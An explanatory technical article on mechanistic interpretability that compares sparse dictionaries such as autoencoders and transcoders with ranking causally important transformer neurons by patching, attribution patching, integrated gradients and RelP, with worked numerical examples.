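# Whether Causal Localisation Can Replace a Learned Sparse Basis in Interpreting Dense Transformers

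## Neurons, sparse dictionaries and causal interventions

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does from its internal parts. Nearly all current large language models are transformers, and the smallest parts researchers usually study in them are neurons, single numbers that the network computes afresh for each piece of text. A model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore tend to train a second network, a sparse dictionary, which re-expresses the model's internal numbers as combinations of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They then interpret the features instead of the neurons.

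A rival proposal skips the dictionary, which takes computation to train and only approximates the original model. The researcher picks an output (say, the model's preference for "Austin" over "Sacramento" as the next word), finds the few neurons that most affect it when changed, and tries to interpret those neurons directly. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post, cautiously proposes that finding the causally important neurons "can partially substitute for a learned sparse basis". Can a few neurons chosen this way be interpreted on their own, or does understanding a model still require a dictionary first?

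### Inside one layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running total, the residual stream, and every layer adds two vectors to it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

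$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}.$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ is the attention output, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ is the output of the feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary. It assigns higher next-token probabilities to tokens with higher logits.

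The first set of weights in an MLP expands the vector at a position into a much longer one, and a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate of the longer vector. The results are the MLP activations, $\mathbf{h}$, and each coordinate of $\mathbf{h}$ is one MLP neuron. The down-projection matrix then maps the activations back to the width of the residual stream, producing the MLP output. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 9,216 neurons in each of its 26 layers, or 239,616 in all.

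Leaving aside bias terms and normalisation, the down-projection is a weighted sum:

$$\mathbf{m} = \sum_{v} h_v \, \mathbf{w}_v,$$

where $\mathbf{w}_v$ is the row of the down-projection matrix that belongs to neuron $v$. So each neuron has one fixed direction, and its activation sets how much of that direction the MLP adds to the stream. The sign counts as well as the size. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), a study of how a model matches verbs to their subjects, describes a neuron in layer 13 whose output direction raises plural verb forms and lowers singular ones. When the subject is singular the neuron's activation is negative, and the same direction, now reversed, raises the singular forms. Anyone who looked only at this neuron's positive activations would miss half of what it does.

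*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why to look at the coordinates of $\mathbf{h}$ rather than those of the residual stream. If we multiply a representation by a random invertible matrix and put the inverse into the weights that follow, the model computes exactly what it did before, but every coordinate has changed. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean something. This argument holds for the residual stream and for the MLP output, which lives in the same space. It fails for the MLP activations, because a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately gives different results if the coordinates are mixed first. Elhage and colleagues call such a coordinate system a privileged basis, and mostly reserve the word "neuron" for its coordinates. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't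 guarantee it.

Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* confirmed that residual-stream coordinates do have some special significance in real models. It provisionally attributes this to the Adam optimiser, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. The term "neuron" is also used inconsistently. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any coordinate of a model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. The "neuron circuits" in that paper and those of Arora and colleagues consist of different objects, so a poor result for one kind of neuron need not carry over to the other.

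### Polysemanticity and superposition

The usual way to find out what a unit represents is activation-based interpretation, which looks at when the unit is active. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source library for this sort of work, describes the routine for dictionary features, and the same routine works for neurons. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and record the unit's activation at every token. They sort the activations into bands and read a sample of passages from each, especially the top band. Listing the output tokens that the unit raises or lowers most also helps. A person or another language model then proposes a label, though Hanna and colleagues note that nobody has settled how best to check the labels.

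Interpreting a neuron from the passages that activate it most depends on those passages having something in common, and often they don't. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and its activation on a given prompt is hard to interpret because a high value could come from any of these four kinds of text.

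The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks, one of which had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

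Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is about 0.31. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, a measurement along feature 2's direction gives 0.31, as though feature 2 were faintly present. Measurements along the two far corners give −0.81, which a nonlinearity can cut to zero. The network can tolerate this interference as long as two features are seldom active together, so superposition helps only when features are sparse. The first of the two coordinates is 1, 0.31 or −0.81 depending on which feature is active, so it responds to all five. Most of the features appear in both coordinates, so neither coordinate fully represents any of those features.

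The number of *almost* perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so in principle a layer with thousands of neurons could hold a vast number of features. How much this happens in real language models is a separate question, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks.

### Dense activations, dense weights, sparse circuits

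"Dense" has two meanings in the literature. A representation is dense when many of its units are active on any given input. MLP activations in ordinary transformers are dense in this way, and a single short prompt produces hundreds of thousands of non-zero values in Gemma-2-2B. A model is dense when most of its weights are non-zero, so that practically every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Some researchers train transformers with mostly zero weights to make them easier to interpret, but this doesn't help interpret existing models. The ordinary transformers discussed here are dense in both senses.

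"Sparse" can also mean that a small number of neurons accounts for a particular behaviour, as it does in the title of Arora and colleagues' paper. Activations can still be dense in this sense, since thousands of neurons may be active on a prompt while a couple of hundred determine the verb. The case for doing without a dictionary depends on this possibility.

### Sparse dictionaries

The most common kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ from one place in the model and tries to rebuild it from a few active features. In the version of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an encoder computes the activation of each feature $i$,

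$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A decoder then adds up the features' directions in proportion to their activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{c},$$

where the decoder weights $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the direction of feature $i$ and $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant vector, also learned.

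Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small, on average over many inputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2.$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that most features stay at zero on most inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. (Without the norm of the decoder weights in the second term, training could dodge the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every decoder direction huge.)

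The number of features $F$ is normally much larger than the length of $\mathbf{x}$ because, under the superposition hypothesis, the model represents more features than $\mathbf{x}$ has dimensions. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Templeton and colleagues used up to about 34 million features for the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active per token on average.

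Reconstruction is never perfect, and the remainder, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, is the error term. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a very small model, it accounted for between 1 and 15% of the variance. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, so the error could be as high as 35%. Marks and colleagues treat the error as one more component of the model, which makes the decomposition exact but includes a component that nobody can interpret.

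An SAE describes a vector at one point and has nothing in it about how the model got from one point to the next. A transcoder does. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), give it nearly the same equations and a different target. The transcoder receives the *input* of an MLP block and learns to predict that block's *output*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1,$$

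where $\mathbf{z}$ holds the feature activations. It is in effect a wider and sparser stand-in for the MLP. The gain is in tracing connections. An SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the influence of an earlier SAE feature on a later one changes from input to input. Between two transcoder features, the direct influence is the earlier feature's activation times a constant that the researcher can compute from the weights alone.

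In a cross-layer transcoder, each layer's features contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones, and each MLP's predicted output is the sum of the contributions it receives. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues replaced a language model's MLPs with such a transcoder and traced computations through the resulting model. This approach also has an error term, the difference between the true and predicted MLP outputs.

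### Ablation and activation patching

Everything so far concerns what a unit responds to. To find out whether the unit affects the model's output, researchers change its value during a computation and see whether and how the output changes.

Ablation removes a unit's information. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) preferred mean ablation in *Interpretability in the Wild* because zero is arbitrary. Later parts of the network may rely on the unit's usual level as a constant, so zeroing it can disrupt computation unrelated to the information the unit carries. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only what varies across the dataset, so the choice of dataset matters. In their task the model had to work out which of two people received a gift, and they averaged over sentences with three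 unrelated names so that the mean would contain no clue to the answer.

Activation patching replaces a unit's value with the one it takes on a different input. Marks and colleagues use the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", with a measure $m$ equal to the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a unit $a$ is

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\left(x_{\mathrm{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\mathrm{patch}})\right) - m(x_{\mathrm{clean}}).$$

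We run the model on "The teacher", replace this one activation with its value from "The teachers", let the rest of the computation proceed, and measure how much the verb preference changes. A large change means that the neuron influences the choice of verb on this pair of inputs.

Patching one unit can shift the output a lot even though other units may carry the same information. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, ran a sound classifier on a recording of rain and patched in activations from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Overwriting the first layer's feed-forward module raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and flipped the answer. Overwriting only the second layer's module, or only the third's, also flipped it.

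Patching also needs a separate run of the model for each unit. Covering every neuron would take 239,616 runs per token position, so in practice researchers estimate the effects from gradients.

### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a subset of units, with the connections between them, that someone proposes as the cause of a behaviour. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two separate nodes. To test a circuit they use two scores, which they take from Marks and colleagues. Write $m(M)$ for the average value of the output measure in the full model, $m(\emptyset)$ for its value with every node ablated, $m(C)$ for its value with everything *outside* the circuit ablated, and $m(M \setminus C)$ for its value with the circuit itself ablated. Then

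$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

Suppose a model's logit for "are" after "The parents" is 4.0 higher than its logit for "is", and ablating all nodes reduces this gap to 0.5. With everything ablated except a proposed circuit of 200 neurons, the gap is 3.3, so the circuit's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. Ablating only those 200 neurons gives a gap of 1.2, so the circuit's completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.2. The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a low score is better, meaning that little of the behaviour remains when the circuit is ablated.

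The completeness score can reveal backup components that the faithfulness score misses. Wang and colleagues traced their gift-giving task in GPT-2 small, an early language model, to 26 attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer). Some of these were backups, which copied the right name to the output only after the researchers had knocked out the heads that normally do it. A circuit without the backups could look perfectly faithful. But when researchers knock out that circuit, the backups take over, so part of the behaviour survives and the completeness score stays above 0.

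Neither score is confined to the range from 0 to 1, because some units push against the right answer and a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M. Definitions also vary. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), Wang and colleagues measured completeness by ablating random parts of the circuit and checking whether the circuit and the full model still behaved alike, so their results aren't comparable with scores from the formula above.

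### Choosing units and saying what they represent

Patching and ablation identify the units that matter for an output, but finding out what those units represent is a separate step. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies subject–verb agreement in the language model Pythia-1B. The researchers first selected candidate neurons with RelP, a gradient-based estimate of causal effect, then examined activations to learn what the neurons represented, which the causal scores could not show. One group of neurons was highly active on plural subjects, and no more active on singular subjects than on words that aren't nouns, so the researchers labelled the group "plural detectors".

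Researchers who use sparse dictionaries also have to rank the features they learn, because, as Hanna and colleagues point out, many features that are active on a prompt have no bearing on the output. Marks and colleagues rank features by the same indirect effect that they compute for neurons, so the dictionary changes which units are ranked. The rival proposal is therefore narrower than it first sounds, since it keeps the ranking and drops only the new units. It relies on the top-ranked neurons being few enough and clear enough to interpret as they are.

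Ranking neurons doesn't change what they respond to. Anthropic's example neuron would still respond to citations and HTTP requests even if it ranked first for a Korean sentence. But a researcher who knows that the neuron matters for that sentence can probably ignore its other meanings, so selection might partly substitute for a dictionary. Superposition can also spread one feature across hundreds of neurons, which is a harder problem to get around. Each neuron in the ranking then carries only a small part of the feature, and the passages that activate any single neuron may never reveal what the feature is.

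## How causally important neurons are found

The simplest way to rank neurons is to patch them one at a time, rerunning the original prompt with a single neuron set to its value from a contrast prompt. Each neuron counts separately at each token position, so a ten-token prompt in Gemma-2-2B needs about 2.4 million runs. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of 2.7 billion for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B. These counts are for one pair of prompts, and most studies average over many pairs. Researchers therefore reserve exact patching for the neurons that a gradient-based estimate ranks highest.

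### δ×gradient

Write $M(a)$ for the output measure as a function of one neuron's activation at one position, with all later layers recomputed. The activation is $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the contrast prompt, and $\delta = a' - a$. Patching has the exact effect $\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$, which we can expand as a Taylor series around $a$:

$$\Delta = \delta\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a} + \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^2\,\frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial a^2} + \dots$$

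If the measure responds to the neuron roughly in a straight line, the first term is enough:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \delta\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

*Do we need sparsity afterall?* calls this product δ×gradient, but most of the literature calls it attribution patching. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.4 on "The teacher" and 2.4 on "The teachers". If the gradient of the logit gap between "are" and "is" with respect to this neuron is 0.3 on "The teacher", then patching in the activation from "The teachers" should increase the gap by about (2.4 − 0.4) × 0.3 = 0.6. A neuron scores zero if its activation doesn't change or if it has no influence on the output.

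The saving comes from backpropagation, which computes the gradient of one output number with respect to every activation in a single backward pass. Two forward passes give the values of $\delta$, so three passes are enough to score every neuron, however many the model has.

Conventions differ between papers. Arora and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their scores have the opposite sign. They also average signed scores over prompt pairs, while Kramár and colleagues average absolute values. If a neuron raises the measure by 1 on half the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its signed average is 0 and its absolute average is 1, so it could rank last by the first method and near the top by the second. Swapping the two prompts can also affect the scores, because the gradient is then taken at the other end of the change, where the slope may be different.

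### Direct logit attribution and activation×gradient

Two similar scores are easy to confuse with δ×gradient. Direct logit attribution follows from the way neurons write to the residual stream. Neuron $v$ adds $h_v \mathbf{w}_v$ to the stream, and at the end the model computes the logit of each token $y$ as the dot product of the normalised stream with a vector $\mathbf{u}_y$. The neuron's direct contribution to the gap between tokens $y$ and $y'$ is therefore

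$$\frac{h_v\,\mathbf{w}_v \cdot (\mathbf{u}_y - \mathbf{u}_{y'})}{r},$$

where $r$ is the scale that the final normalisation divides by. This takes no backward pass, but it leaves out everything that later layers do with the neuron's output. A neuron in layer 3 might have no direct effect on either logit and still settle the answer, by switching on neurons in layer 10 that do. The gradient adds up all of these routes.

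Activation×gradient replaces the $\delta$ in δ×gradient with the activation itself. It estimates how much the output measure would fall if we set the neuron to zero. It needs no contrast prompt, and Arora and colleagues use it for text with no natural counterpart. Suppose the output measure is the logit of "Austin", and a neuron has activation 3.0 and gradient 0.2 on a question about Texas. Its activation×gradient score is 0.6. If its activation is also 3.0 on a matching question about California, its δ×gradient score is 0. Both scores are correct, because setting the neuron to zero would lower the logit by about 0.6, while giving it the value from the California question would change nothing.

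### Integrated gradients

δ×gradient uses the slope at one point, which is misleading if the curve bends between $a$ and $a'$. Integrated gradients uses the average slope along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \delta \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}(a + \alpha\delta)\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\delta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\!\left(a + \tfrac{i}{n}\delta\right).$$

Suppose the measure levels off as the activation grows, following $M(a) = a - a^2/4$, and patching raises the activation from 0 to 2. The true effect is 1. The slope at 0 is 1, so δ×gradient gives 2, twice the true effect. The sum above gives 0.9 with ten steps, the number Arora and colleagues use.

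If we move one neuron alone, the integral exactly equals the patching effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. A single patched run gives the same number without the ten gradients, so there is no reason to compute the integral. Integrated gradients saves work only if many neurons move together and share the same passes. Each neuron's slope then comes from a network in which the other neurons have moved too, so the result is no longer the effect of patching that neuron alone. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ran the one-at-a-time version on attention heads. They put the compute time for models of 8 billion parameters or more at about 25 GPU-days per task, and there are far fewer heads than neurons.

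The method was designed to score a network's inputs, and researchers have adapted it to internal units in several ways. Marks and colleagues set the activations themselves to intermediate values, as in the formula above. Another version, IG-inputs, moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other in steps and recomputes the activations at each step. It then averages the gradients across the steps and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. Conductance, which Arora and colleagues consider arguably the most principled version, moves the inputs in the same way but weights each gradient by how much the activation changed in that step. If an activation changes during only one step, conductance counts only the gradient at that step, whereas IG-inputs weights the gradients from all steps equally. Two papers that both report "integrated gradients" may therefore rank the same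 neurons differently.

### RelP

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the form of δ×gradient but computes the gradient differently. It draws on layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining classifiers that divides the output among the units of each layer in turn. RelP takes the gradient from a replacement model, a copy of the network that treats certain quantities as constants during the backward pass. On the given prompt, the copy has the same activations and logits as the original but different gradients.

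The choice of what to freeze is easiest to follow through a theorem of Euler's. If multiplying all the inputs of a function $f$ by $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha^k$, then

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\,f(\mathbf{x}).$$

The left-hand side is the total activation×gradient score of the inputs. When $k = 1$, the scores add up to the output, so the total stays the same as scores are passed back through the network. Several operations in a transformer have a different $k$ or no $k$ at all.

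**Normalisation.** Before each block, the model divides the residual stream by its root mean square. Doubling the stream leaves the result unchanged, so $k = 0$ and the input scores add up to almost zero, however important the stream is. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call this kind of loss "relevance collapse". RelP holds the divisor fixed, so the step becomes multiplication by a constant, for which $k = 1$.

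**Attention weights.** An attention head outputs a weighted sum $\sum_k A_{qk} \mathbf{v}_k$ of vectors from other positions, and the weights $A_{qk}$ also depend on the stream. RelP freezes the weights, which makes the output linear in the vectors $\mathbf{v}_k$. It therefore captures a neuron's effect on what a later head carries over, but not its effect on where that head attends.

**Gate nonlinearity.** Llama models use the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. SiLU reaches its minimum near $x = -1.28$, where its slope is 0 but its output is about −0.28, so multiplying the input by the ordinary gradient would attribute none of the output to the input. RelP instead treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant fixed at its current value, about 0.22. The slope is then 0.22, and input times slope is −1.28 × 0.22 ≈ −0.28, which matches the output. The same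 method works for GELU, a similar function used in other models.

**The half rule.** In most recent models each MLP neuron is a product of two quantities that both depend on the block's input $\mathbf{x}$:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad g = \mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x}, \qquad u = \mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{up}} \cdot \mathbf{x}.$$

With the nonlinearity frozen at $s = \sigma(g)$, this becomes $h = s\,g\,u$. By the product rule, the total score of the inputs is

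$$\mathbf{x} \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial \mathbf{x}} = s\,(u\,\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{gate}} + g\,\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{up}}) \cdot \mathbf{x} = s\,(ug + gu) = 2h.$$

Doubling $\mathbf{x}$ doubles both factors and quadruples $h$, so $k = 2$, and each gated MLP on the backward pass doubles the attribution. A path through three of them would get eight times the correct attribution. The half rule divides the gradient by two at each product, which restores the total to $h$.

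The half rule makes RelP better suited to large changes such as ablation than to small ones. Take $g = 2$, $u = 3$ and $s = 0.88$, so that $h = 5.28$. If we remove $\mathbf{x}$ altogether, $h$ falls by 5.28. The half rule gives exactly that, while the ordinary gradient gives 10.56. But if $\mathbf{x}$ grows by 1% and $s$ stays fixed, $h$ grows by about 2%, as the ordinary gradient predicts, while the half rule predicts only 1%.

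When all four changes are made and biases are ignored, the activation×gradient scores at each layer add up to the output measure. Arora and colleagues prove this property, which they call completeness (unrelated to the circuit score of the same name). Like δ×gradient, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 prompt pairs from Wang and colleagues' gift-giving task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP improved the correlation less for attention outputs. These correlations are for whole MLP or attention outputs, with the scores summed over all coordinates. A method can get a block's total right without ranking the neurons inside it correctly. The evidence on single neurons comes from Arora and colleagues,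 who were the first to apply RelP to them. They judged each ranking by the circuits it produced in the original, unfrozen model, and RelP produced smaller circuits than integrated gradients did.

They also used RelP to score the connections between neurons, by taking the gradient of a later neuron, instead of the output measure, with respect to an earlier one. That gradient would normally include every path between the two neurons, so they blocked it at the MLPs in between to isolate the direct connection.

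### A two-neuron example

None of these refinements changes what the top-ranked neurons respond to. Suppose that two neurons hold three features in superposition, in directions 120° apart:

$$\mathbf{w}_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad \mathbf{w}_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad \mathbf{w}_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.866).$$

When only feature $i$ is active, the activation vector $\mathbf{a}$ equals $\mathbf{w}_i$. The model's logit for feature $i$ is $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{a}$. The original prompt contains feature 2 and the contrast prompt contains feature 1. We measure the output as the logit for feature 1 minus the logit for feature 2, which is $(\mathbf{w}_1 - \mathbf{w}_2) \cdot \mathbf{a}$.

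The change in activations is $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{w}_1 - \mathbf{w}_2 = (1.5,\ -0.866)$, and the gradient is the same vector. Multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate gives scores of 2.25 for neuron 1 and 0.75 for neuron 2. Because everything here is linear, the scores add up to exactly the change in the measure, which rises by 3, from −1.5 to 1.5.

Neuron 1 accounts for 75% of the effect. Its activation is 1 when feature 1 is present and −0.5 when feature 2 is, so in this contrast it looks like a reliable detector for feature 1. But its activation is also −0.5 when feature 3 is present, so we can't tell from a reading of −0.5 whether feature 2 or feature 3 is present. Positive readings can be ambiguous too. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.866), and neuron 1 has the same value as when feature 1 is present alone at half strength.

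A different contrast also gives a different ranking. Going from feature 3 to feature 2, with the output measure changed to match, neuron 1 scores 0 and neuron 2 scores 3, so neuron 1 drops out of the ranking. Ranking finds the neurons that move a particular output between particular prompts, but it does not remove polysemanticity. Someone who only looks at prompts with feature 1 or feature 2 can easily interpret neuron 1, but their label will fail on text that contains feature 3.

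### Which coordinates to rank

The scores in the example also depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes changes how the total is split between the coordinates, but the total stays at 3 because it is the dot product of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and the gradient. If we turn the axes 30° clockwise, so that one of them lies along $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the scores become 3 and 0, and only one unit appears to matter. If we turn them another 45°, the scores become 1.5 and 1.5, and the same model appears to have two equally important units.

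The toy model is linear, so no set of axes in it is better than another. The same is roughly true of the MLP output and the residual stream, so a ranking of their coordinates depends partly on chance in training. The MLP activations have the privileged basis that Elhage and colleagues describe, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. In a gated MLP, the coordinate-by-coordinate product of the two factors also fixes the axes. A ranking of MLP neurons therefore compares units that the architecture defines, though the privileged basis can't make any of them monosemantic.

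Arora and colleagues found that using MLP activations as neurons, instead of coordinates of the MLP output, made their circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used the output coordinates. Integrated gradients gave the activations more widely spread scores with more extreme values, so a method that picks the top scorers needed fewer of them. The top-scoring MLP outputs were also mostly in the last two layers, whereas the top-scoring activations came from all depths.

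They hypothesise that the privileged basis explains this, which is plausible. An MLP block has several times as many activations as output coordinates, so without some other factor the effect should have been spread more thinly over the activations, but they found it was more concentrated.

### How far off the estimates are

δ×gradient mainly omits the second-order term, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^2\,\partial^2 M/\partial a^2$. For neurons measured before their nonlinearity, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own nonlinearity, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the scores with the nonlinearity's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction, so they computed the network-level term instead, which took one extra backward pass.

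This reduced the error by 72–90% for attention heads and by 56–67% for neurons measured before the nonlinearity, but by only 2–7% for neurons measured after it, which are the ones discussed here. Zhang and Wang interpret the small gain as evidence that the output responds almost linearly to these activations. But the gain would also be small if most of the error came from higher-order terms, which the correction can't remove, so the small gain alone doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

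*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) provides better evidence by comparing the estimates with exact patching for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B and two larger Qwen models. One test started with the estimates for a whole layer of Gemma-2-9B, up to 14,336 neurons, and replaced the largest with exact measurements until the total error fell to 1% of the total effect. This took 32 measurements per layer for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for the gift-giving task and 5,664 for completing factual statements.

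The reliability of the scores therefore depends heavily on the task. But with only 256 exact measurements per layer, the researchers recovered the ten most important neurons almost perfectly on all three tasks. The proposal to skip the dictionary requires finding the top few neurons, which is much easier than estimating every effect size accurately.

Zhang and colleagues also found that on any one prompt most of the errors have the same sign. They measured the effects of a small sample of neurons exactly and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. This reduced the average error on Gemma by 17–26% compared with using all the exact measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. Shifting the estimates by the same amount can't change their order, though it can change which are largest in absolute value. The correction is therefore more useful for estimating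 effect sizes than for ranking neurons.

Attribution patching has been less accurate for other kinds of unit. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) used it to score the connections between model components and found a weak relation between estimated and exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates about twice the true size. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found an attention head that ranked 7th by exact patching on the gift-giving task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by more than a factor of four.

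### Saturation and false negatives

The worst misses happen where a curve is flat. Suppose an attention weight depends on some quantity through the logistic function, and patching changes that quantity from 6 to −6. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of almost −1. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −0.03. Kramár and colleagues found many such errors among the queries and keys from which a head computes its attention weights. They fixed most of them by recomputing the weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. The same problem can affect an MLP neuron that works by changing a later head's attention. RelP doesn't solve it, because it freezes the attention weights, which makes the slope along that path zero.

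Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to screen neurons, by sorting them by estimated effect and then patching from the top down to measure their exact effects. This exposes neurons whose scores were too high, but it misses those whose scores were wrongly close to zero, because they are too far down the list to be patched. To check for missed effects, they patch random groups of the remaining units, which puts a statistical limit on how large those effects could be.

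### Compensation and interaction

Even exact patching of every neuron would have some limits. If a neuron raises the right answer's logit by 1.0 along the direct path and this causes later layers to lower it by 0.9, exact patching measures the total effect, 0.1, while direct logit attribution gives 1.0. A low patching score therefore doesn't mean that the neuron contributed little to the answer, since later layers may compensate when it is removed, as Wang and colleagues' backup heads did.

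Using gradients makes this worse. If the estimate of the later layers' response is off by 10%, at −0.99 instead of −0.9, the total is 0.01 instead of 0.1. Kramár and colleagues found neurons with this problem too. They recompute the scores once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values, so that a chance cancellation can't hide a neuron in every version. For Gemma-2-2B, this would require 26 extra backward passes per prompt pair.

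Neurons also interact. If an output equals the larger of two activations, and both go from 1 to 0 between the prompts, patching either neuron alone changes nothing because the other keeps the output at 1, but patching both lowers it by 1. If the output were the *product* of the two, patching either or both would lower it by 1, so adding up the single effects would give twice the true total. In the Taylor series, these interactions are terms of the form $\delta_i H_{ij} \delta_j$, where $H_{ij}$ measures how much neuron $j$ changes the slope for neuron $i$. A set of 200 neurons has 19,900 such pairs, and no ranking of single neurons includes any of them. This is why Zhang and colleagues caution that even accurate scores for single units don't guarantee a faithful circuit. Knowing what a group of neurons does together requires patching or ablating the group.

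### The question behind the ranking

Every score depends on the output measure and the contrast prompt. If the measure is the logit of "Austin" alone, neurons that raise the logits of all place names will rank high. If it is the gap between the logits of "Austin" and "Sacramento", the effects of those neurons cancel out, leaving the neurons that raise "Austin" more than "Sacramento". The contrast prompt also affects which neurons rank high. "The teacher" and "The teachers" differ only in number, so few neurons unrelated to number will have a large $\delta$. If the contrast is "The rivers" instead, neurons for schools and water also enter the ranking if they influence the verb.

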